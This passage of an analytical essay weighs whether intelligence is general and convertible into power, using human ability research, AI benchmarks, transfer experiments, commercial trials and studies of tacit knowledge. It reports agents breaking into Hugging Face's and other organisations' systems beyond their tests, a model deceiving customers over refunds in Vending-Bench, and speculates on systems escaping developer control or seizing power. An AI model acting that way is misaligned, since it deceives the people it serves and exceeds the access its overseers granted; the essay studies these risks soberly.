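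The raw correlation behind the headline figure was only 0.28, and two corrections raised it. The first allows for supervisors' ratings being an unreliable measure of performance. If the reliability of the ratings is 0.6, dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.6 gives 0.36. The second allows for *restriction of range*. A firm that hires only high scorers never sees how low scorers would have done, and the correlation among the people it employs is lower than it would be among everyone who applied. The corrected correlation is

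r′ = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. With U at 1.5, a correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.50, almost exactly Schmidt and Hunter's figure.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that researchers had mostly been wrong to make the second correction. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job and whose employers had not used the test to choose them. The range of scores among such people is usually almost as wide as among applicants. But researchers had taken a value of U from the few studies in which employers did hire by test score and applied it to all the others. Without that correction, and after combining several earlier reviews, Sackett and colleagues put the correlation at 0.31.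 For structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, the correlation was higher, at 0.42.

Their critics have not accepted this. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the correction for studies of existing employees and denies that the true figure is much lower than the old one. Others object that the new estimate does not account for job complexity. The critics are right that the range of ability among employees can narrow without a hiring test, since people who find a job too difficult tend to leave it. But they would need to show that it narrows by as much as the old correction assumed. In 2024 Sackett and different co-authors also arrived at a lower figure, 0.22, using only studies from this century.

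The practical difference is smaller than the argument might suggest. If two workers are picked at random, the one with the higher score does the job better about 67 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.51, 60 per cent with 0.31 and 57 per cent with 0.22. The correlation is positive in nearly every kind of job studied, which is more relevant to fungibility. Baldwin ranks resources by whether their effects are both large and consistent. By that standard, the ability that tests measure has consistent but not very large effects.

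### Near the top of the pay scale

Doing well in an ordinary job is different from having power, so this section also considers people who became rich or won high office. The Nordic countries have unusually good records for this, because for decades they tested nearly all young men for military service, and researchers can match the scores to tax records from many years later. However, the records include few women.

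*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) followed about 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which about one person in six reaches. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that extreme success owes more to "family resources or luck" than to ability.

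The modest average ability of the top earners needs no special explanation. The top 1 per cent on any normally distributed measure average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If earnings, suitably scaled, correlated with ability at 0.4, the top 1 per cent of earners would average 0.4 × 2.7, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the mean in ability. The levelling off is more surprising, because on the same assumption average ability would rise from about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean for men at the 90th percentile of earnings to about 1.1 for those in the top 1 per cent.

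Studies of Finland and Norway have not found the plateau. Terviö ran a similar analysis on Finnish records, with a core sample of 336,000 men, and got a curve much like the Swedish one for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. Above that, the Finnish curve became steeper. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentile points higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Statistics Finland replaces the highest wages with a single figure to hide them, which should have flattened the curve if it had any effect. With Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, Terviö then found the same result for Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints the abstract.

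Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. One possibility he raises is that the countries draw the line between earnings and capital income in different places, which would matter most for the highest earners. Another Swedish study, *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023), makes this more plausible. It found that ability was almost three times as strongly related to capital income as to earnings. One standard deviation of ability went with roughly 20 per cent more earnings, but with around 80 per cent more interest, dividends and capital gains among men who had any. A study of wages alone could therefore miss some of the ablest Swedes' income. However, when Terviö left business owners' income out of the Finnish data, it made little difference.

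On balance, the plateau seems specific to Swedish wages rather than a general limit on what ability can earn. The results for capital income are also some of the best evidence that ability is convertible, as well as useful at work. Controlling for the men's existing savings or inheritances barely changed the relationship between ability and capital income. Comparing brothers weakened it, but capital income was still more than twice as closely related to ability as earnings were. More able men also got higher returns on their wealth.

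Even in Finland and Norway, high ability does not guarantee high earnings. Some men with high scores earned very little, though men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top earners. Only 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. Ability seems to be one of several factors behind high earnings, which are hard to reach without it but also depend on other things.

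### Chief executives and politicians

Chief executives control more people and money than most high earners. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, matched the army test results of more than a million Swedish men with records of who later ran a company. They combined cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability (which army psychologists judged in an interview) and height into one measure. The heads of large companies were in the top 5 per cent of the population on this measure but in the top 0.2 per cent for pay. The three traits explained less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and other people's. On cognitive ability alone, the median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent.

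Five per cent of a million men is 50,000, and Sweden has far fewer large companies than that, so most men with the traits of a chief executive never become one. The later version of *Are CEOs born leaders?* also reports that chief executives stand out from doctors, lawyers and other skilled professionals mainly in non-cognitive ability.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues studied every municipal politician and member of parliament in Sweden. The politicians scored higher on cognitive ability and leadership than the people they represented, even though able people might earn more outside politics. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so family privilege does not fully explain the difference. The politicians came from rich and poor homes in roughly the same proportions as the population.

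Swedish parties draw up the lists of candidates, so the result partly reflects what parties look for. A system that depends more on private money might select differently. Among people in prestigious occupations, differences in ability seem to matter less. Linköping University (2023), Keuschnigg's employer, reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

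These studies show that ability helps people reach positions that carry power, in peaceful countries with good schools, where other people fill those positions by fairly open rules. None of the studies measures power in Dahl's sense, since a member of parliament may have a high score and no influence on any vote. Nor do they measure how far ability would help somebody take a position by force.

### Does learning one thing help with another?

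The general factor describes differences between people. Somebody who is good at chess is probably above average at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that learning chess would improve their mathematics. Psychologists call that kind of improvement *far transfer*, and they have had great trouble finding it.

In the late 1970s, Anders Ericsson and two colleagues trained a student to repeat lists of digits. He started with about seven, like most people, and could repeat 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six, because the practice had taught him a method for remembering digits without improving his memory in general.

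Chess expertise is similar. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a board for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about four times as many pieces correctly as a beginner when the position came from a real game, but did hardly any better when the pieces were arranged randomly. Chess also does not seem to help children at school. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a trial in 100 English primary schools, with some randomly chosen to give their pupils 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, the lessons had made no difference to test results in mathematics, reading or science.

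Commercial "brain training" has done no better. Adrian Owen and colleagues had 11,430 volunteers practise reasoning, memory and attention online for six weeks. The volunteers got better at every task they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. Some smaller experiments found that memory training raised scores on reasoning tests, but the gains mostly disappeared when researchers compared the trainees with people who had done another demanding activity instead. This suggests that the trainees had improved because they expected to.

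Schooling may be an exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people, many of which used changes in the school-leaving age, and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Psychologists disagree about whether the gain is in general ability or in a range of particular skills that the tests use. Either way, a year at school involves over a thousand hours of practice in many subjects, so the gain doesn't show that practising one skill improves all the others.

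People are therefore versatile mainly because they can learn many things, but they have to learn most of them separately. Simons still had to spend years learning how markets behave. Turning ability into skill takes time, though less for some people than for others, and skill in one field transfers poorly to others.

### What the human evidence can say about AI

All the people in these studies have the same kind of brain, and their abilities vary little compared with the differences at issue in arguments about superintelligence. Restriction of range therefore applies to the whole human species. If the correlation between ability and performance is 0.31 among people, the formula above gives 0.96 for a population whose abilities are spread ten times as widely. So the weak correlations among humans do not prove that a much larger difference in ability would matter little.

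The formula assumes that each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to performance at every level. Nobody can check this beyond the human range, and even within it the pattern differs between countries. Among the top tenth of earners, average ability levels off in Sweden but rises more steeply in Finland and Norway. The studies described here are consistent both with returns to intelligence that level off and with returns that keep rising. A general factor among people also does not imply one among AI models, which would need separate evidence.

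Becker's distinction applies fairly well to AI. A broadly trained language model is useful to almost any customer, like general human capital, while a hospital that adapts the model to its own records and procedures adds something useful only there. Lazear's weights also apply, since each task draws on a different mix of the model's abilities.

Becker's account of who pays for general training does not carry over to AI systems, because it depends on the worker owning her skills and being free to leave with them. An AI system cannot resign and take a job with a competitor. The company that trained it can sell its general abilities to every customer at once, so general training is the kind most worth paying for. This probably helps explain why private companies spend billions on it, when Becker's employers would spend nothing. The company's hold on these abilities is incomplete, since a rival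 can steal the model, imitate its answers or hire the engineers who built it. The cost of retraining also differs greatly between an AI system and a person. A system that escaped its developer's control would be more like Becker's worker, able to use its general abilities for its own purposes.

The failure of far transfer in people is also a weaker guide to AI than it may appear. A person has limited time to study medicine, law and engineering. Developers can train one system on all three, so it doesn't matter much whether learning law makes it better at medicine. Transfer still matters when a task has little training material. Taking power from a modern government is probably such a task, because there are few successful examples to learn from.

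## How general are the abilities of current AI systems?

Language models can write software, translate poems, answer medical questions and plan a holiday, but this doesn't show that one general ability lies behind all these uses. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A Swiss army knife has many uses, but sharpening the blade doesn't improve the corkscrew. If an AI system were like the knife, it could still be very useful, but its developers would have to improve each ability separately, and it might fail at any task they had not prepared it for.

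### One score from many tests

Researchers look for a general factor in AI much as Spearman did in schoolchildren, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of school subjects. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the scores had a strong general factor. Bigger models scored higher on it, though with diminishing returns.

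Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds the same pattern in newer, harder benchmarks. Across pairs of benchmarks, the median correlation between model rankings is 0.73. It is 0.79 when both benchmarks are of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 when they are of different kinds.

These correlations are higher than psychologists usually find between mental tests, partly because the models were released years apart, and a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 at almost anything. Similarly, if a school gave one spelling test to pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size would predict the results quite well, because older pupils tend to have bigger feet and spell better. Epoch AI itself warns of this effect, and adds that rankings might differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

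Epoch also combines more than 40 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 2 and a model has a C of 2. It should score 88 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and 12 per cent on one with a difficulty of 3. If its capability rises to 3, the scores become 98 and 50 per cent, so the same improvement looks small on the easy test and large on the hard one.

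A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method still works because the benchmarks overlap. If one model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its scores show how much harder the new one is. That makes it possible to compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with a model tested only on the new one.

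The index cannot prove that AI models have a general ability, because the formula assumes one by giving each model only one C. Ho and colleagues accept that this assumption is strictly false and defend it as the simplest thing to try. The formula works fairly well, explaining an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

A fairer test is to let the data determine the number of factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation, roughly what g accounts for in people, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. However, the analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike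 than they are.

A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that take many steps with software tools, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which has concentrated on coding.

The number of factors also depends on which tests and models go into the analysis. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor that Ilić reported with a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out important abilities. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch's general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber score. An index of general capability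 thus has the same weakness as an index of national power, because somebody has to choose what to include in it.

### Shared ability or shared training?

A general factor might reflect what models were trained on rather than a general ability to solve problems. Ilić and Gignac raise this objection to their own result and leave open whether the models show intelligence or only achievement. *Defining Intelligence* argues that current ways of training and testing AI can be expected to produce achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, which it defines as the greatest capacity to reach *novel* goals. A pupil who has practised on last year's exam papers in every subject will do well in every subject, but the marks will not show how he would handle a new kind of question.

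Models' scores would probably rise together even if the underlying abilities were unrelated, because developers train on much the same internet text, and a company with a bigger budget can buy more data and computing power for every subject. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well a model does at very different tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers do the work for each.

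Epoch treats Claude's unusual profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Its later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that recent Claude models were still better at software than expected from their general scores. But their shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for the two newest models it covered. That could happen in either world, because Anthropic may have started working harder on mathematics.

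The difference matters most for tasks with little training data, such as seizing power. In the deep world, a system that keeps getting better at coding and chemistry would also get better at deceiving an intelligence service, whereas in the contingent world somebody would have to train it to do that.

### What mathematics lessons do for a model

Training experiments come closer to distinguishing the two worlds, because researchers can teach a model one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 existing models trained to reason. For most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields.

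They then trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One method was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by a larger model. The other was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts the problems itself and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group.

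| Type of test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, following instructions and similar | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for one of these averages, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods taught the model mathematics. Imitation more than halved its scores on conversation and instructions, while reinforcement learning raised them. Reinforcement learning's result is better than the record of far transfer in people, where chess lessons did not improve school mathematics. But much of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The low initial score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, which many kinds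 of further training could have corrected. Without the planning test, the average score for other reasoning rises by about ten points instead of 21.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the result look less general. The study used mathematics problems from the same collection to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size. Both models improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, one improved and the other got worse, although the training data were identical.

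Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each of the strategies it already has. That helps with a new task if the favoured strategies suit it, and hurts if they crowd out the ones it needs. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and sorted the answers by strategy, such as deriving a formula or searching through every possibility. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training may also add strategies, since about 13 per cent of the later answers used one missing from the earlier 16, but a larger sample from before training might have included those strategies too.

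Transfer is weaker still when the model acts in a different environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in one of five simulated settings, including an online shop, a household and a simple grid world, and then tested them in the other four. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training setting, while the average change in the others ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of seven. Training in the grid world raised the larger model's score there from 67 to 89 but cut its shopping score from 29 to 10.

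The models generalised well within a single environment. Training the larger model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60 points. Training in several environments, either one after another or all together, also worked, with little forgetting. The obvious way to get a versatile agent is therefore to train it on many different tasks.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found broader transfer after training a model to predict what a computer would do in response to typed commands. The model's score on these predictions rose by 14 points. Without further training, its predictions also improved by 5 to 12 points in software repair, web search and calls to outside software tools. The paper concludes that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within the first ten steps of training, so the model may partly have been learning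 what sort of answer would earn a reward.

AI models seem to transfer skills less well to unfamiliar kinds of problem. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compared training in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Only training on logic brought the model to about 97 per cent on the logic test, while training on mathematics and science left it at around 30. Training on other subjects hardly helped with puzzles. The paper suggests that the text that models first learn from contains few such problems, so training on other subjects has little to build on. If that is right, transfer is weakest in tasks with hardly any examples to learn from, where it would be most valuable.

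All of these experiments used models far smaller than the best commercial ones, which may transfer more of what they learn. Even the best models do not seem to pick up new skills through practice as people do. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has them play a complicated board game repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they showed little sign of learning from experience. A model's versatility therefore comes mostly from its training, although people can give it new instructions and documents at any time.

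### Good at code, slow with a mouse

Training on everything at once produces very broad but uneven abilities. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared horizons on nine existing benchmarks and on data from self-driving cars. For software, mathematics competitions and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 minutes to a little over three hours. For operating a computer through its screen, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter, or a couple of minutes at most.

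The estimates are rough. METR often had to guess how long tasks would take people, and in one computer-use benchmark 75 per cent of failures were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks, which reflect poor tools as much as poor thinking. Time horizons for computer use were also doubling about as fast as those for software, and were only two years behind. Self-driving was the exception, with horizons doubling about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for the intellectual tasks.

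Computer use has improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's new flagship model in September 2026, reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a later test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures on a different set of tasks, so they do not give a time horizon. But the best models are no longer limited to two-minute jobs on a screen, so the weakness of 2025 was at least partly temporary.

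Abilities are uneven within a field too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on software tasks, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also finds that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

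The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer than most to measuring what *Defining Intelligence* calls for. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the aim by playing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that figure using OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains as it plays. With the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

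Either result is strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they have learned, unless OpenAI trained Astra on very similar games. But 37 points is a large difference for the same model in the same games. Some of an AI system's apparent intelligence comes from the software around the model, which complements it much as a notebook complements a person with a poor memory. An estimate of what the model can do therefore has to specify that software.

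### Can the ability earn a living?

Benchmarks are easier than most real work because someone has already defined the task and how to score it. Trials with money at stake test whether an AI system can convert its ability into another resource.

The start-up Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, against about $840 for the one person who tried. It lost money in its worst run, and other runs collapsed over small mistakes, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it had not. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a longer version that simulates a year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 raised its profits partly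 through dishonesty, such as promising a customer a refund and not paying it.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes at a loss, and it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15. A second phase later that year used newer models, better record-keeping and stricter procedures. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk Claude into bad decisions. Wall Street Journal journalists who tested a similar machine persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a games console.

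When Claude ran a shop in Project Vend, it knew far more about retail than most shopkeepers. But running a shop also requires refusing customers, and Claude, which developers had trained to be helpful, struggled to do this. A thief or a rival would have exploited this weakness more thoroughly than Anthropic's staff did. Much of the later improvement came from procedures that any business could give a new employee, so the failure was not simply a lack of intelligence.

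The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, covers a wider range of paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as architectural drawings, animations and computer games. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI system's version. The best system at the launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a month later, succeeded on 3.75 per cent. The systems often delivered corrupt files or left the work unfinished.

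Those rates are about a year old and probably too low for the models of late 2026. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its index rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026. When the index began, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so this rise would correspond to almost two doublings if that relationship still holds. But METR measures time horizons on automatically scored software tasks, and a longer horizon on those tasks does not guarantee that a model can produce a usable floor plan.

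Research combines well-defined work with work that is hard to assess. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model had much the same result. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, the agents' success at engineering and failure to produce acceptable research fit the divide METR found between work a program can check and work that needs a person's judgement.

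### Getting into computers

AI systems have been much better at using their abilities to gain access to computers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks, where reaching the final target takes a long series of steps. Earlier models stalled partway, but some 2026 models have completed whole attacks that would take a human expert many hours. The simulations usually lack the staff who would monitor a real network, so success in them does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

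Events outside the laboratory have removed some of that doubt. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. There are also signs that AI is finding software flaws on a large scale. Epoch AI reports that 21 prominent organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws by itself.

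This counts as conversion because the agents used skill to gain access they had not been given, against the owners' wishes. In Baldwin's terms, the scope was narrow, since they gained entry only to certain machines, but the domain could be very wide, because thousands of organisations run the same software.

Computer security is probably an unusually favourable field for AI, however, for several reasons:

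- A program can check whether an attack worked, so developers can train models on it by reinforcement learning.
- The internet holds an enormous amount of code to learn from, including published descriptions of past flaws.
- The whole task happens inside computers, with no cells to grow, as in a biology laboratory, and no customer to satisfy.
- An attacker can fail hundreds of times at little cost and needs to succeed only once, unless the defender notices.

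Few of these conditions hold for winning an election or commanding an army. An attack on a parliament's computers might reveal members' secrets, but someone would still have to use the secrets to change votes, and the members might go to the police.

In these incidents, the companies had also supplied the agents with computing power, hacking tools and, in OpenAI's case, a task that called for hacking. A system acting alone would need to obtain computing power and keep it. Access to a hacked system is also hard to store for later use, since an owner who discovers an intruder can change the passwords and repair the flaw. Defenders can use the same ability. Most of the flaws in Epoch's count became public because the organisations responsible for the software disclosed them, and some had used Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers had access to it.

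### Versatile, convertible or interchangeable?

The case for versatility is strongest. In November 2026, two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, led tests in fields with little in common. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Astra was first at scientific work with software tools, building three-dimensional scenes and planning for robots, while Fable was first at reasoning about physics and at factual knowledge. No weapon has such varied uses. But the training experiments suggest that this versatility comes mostly from studying many subjects, and the tests are weak evidence of ability in fields without benchmarks. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks hardly measure.

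How easily an AI system can convert its skill into something else depends on what it is trying to get. In trials with published results, models working alone seemed good at gaining access to poorly defended computers but were bad at making money. Companies earn a great deal by selling the same abilities to people who check the output, so the abilities are worth money to their owner, but this doesn't show that a system could collect the money for itself.

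Models with the same overall score are not always interchangeable in the way dollars are, though this is the sense of fungibility that a single index most encourages people to assume. Equal totals can hide different strengths, as Claude's scores in software and mathematics show, and models also fail on different tasks within the same field. Artificial Analysis puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on its overall index at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, so a customer might conclude that Sol can replace Astra. But a hospital that swaps one model for another with the same score still has to test the new one on its own records.

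## How much do tacit and local knowledge limit general intelligence?

A hospital has to test a new AI model on its own records partly because they contain facts that no general training could supply, such as which ward is short of staff this week. This is *local knowledge*. Anyone could write it down in a sentence, but it is true of only one place and perhaps for only a few days. An experienced nurse on that ward may also sense that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it. Her skill is *tacit knowledge*, which may last her whole career but which she can't put into words. A very intelligent outsider might lack both kinds of knowledge, for different reasons.

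### Polanyi and Hayek

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist in Britain who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis's article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi's motive was partly political. He feared that governments would try to plan science. If research depended on personal skill that only working scientists had, officials could not manage it for them.

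Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued against centrally planning a whole economy. Hayek pointed out that nearly everyone has some advantage over everyone else because he knows the particular circumstances around him. One example is a shipper who earns his living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. A central board could not collect all such facts before they changed, and its statistics would have to lump together goods that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

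Greater reasoning power doesn't directly solve Hayek's problem, because no one can work out the missing facts by thinking alone. Suppose any fact about a chain's shops has a 20 per cent chance of going out of date each day, and head office spends three days collecting the facts and two days deciding what to do. When it acts, the chance that a given fact is still true is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. An AI system that decided instantly would raise this to 0.8³, or 51 per cent, and more intelligence would raise it no further. If sensors in the shops also reported every hour, the figure would be 99 per cent. The limit is not absolute, because a clever analyst can sometimes infer a local fact from others, for instance by guessing from the weather that umbrellas are selling out.

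The tacit knowledge Polanyi described poses a different problem because it may stay the same for decades. A physicist who can derive the equations for balancing a bicycle will still fall off on the first try. More intelligence might shorten the practice, but nobody has shown that it can replace practice.

### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

The best-known evidence on tacit knowledge in science comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded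 from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or hired somebody who had worked there.

Even the people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of a transformer property that everyone then thought insignificant, and a visitor noticed this only because he had built such lasers himself. Another laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible, but a second filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely.

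The scientists could have shared some of the missing knowledge but chose not to, so that part was not tacit. One told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Another said that articles contained enough to prove that the authors had built the device but never enough to let anyone else build it. The study is therefore strong evidence that the written sources were inadequate, but weaker evidence that they could not have been adequate. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

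Russian physicists measured how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating, and Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of this delay to tacit knowledge. One detail was greasing a thread used in the experiment, according to Nature's *The trouble with replication*. Anyone could have described that in a sentence, but somebody first had to realise that it mattered.

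### Copying the bomb

Even with a great deal of money and talent, governments have been slow to copy nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied these efforts in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the historical record and interviews with designers. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, but Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

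*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by two sociologists for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, argued that states could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because the practical skills would die with the last designers even though the textbooks would survive. The United States then had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, who insisted that their computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement.

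The Soviet delay is hard to attribute to tacit knowledge alone, because the country also had to build a nuclear industry after a devastating war. Dennis describes a case without that problem. In 1952 the United States decided to set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything the first had written. Their first two tests failed, but Livermore was also trying new designs, so inexperience may be only part of the reason.

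### Rediscovery at a price

The Soviet, British and Livermore designers all eventually succeeded. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a secret weapons programme, though it will cause more early failures and make the programme slower and more expensive. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Collins did not rule out that written sources could be enough, because a laboratory might simply reinvent the laser. Two European laboratories were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building an advanced version.

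Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the American government's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they never had to build the bomb, so the experiment tested reasoning much more than manual skill.

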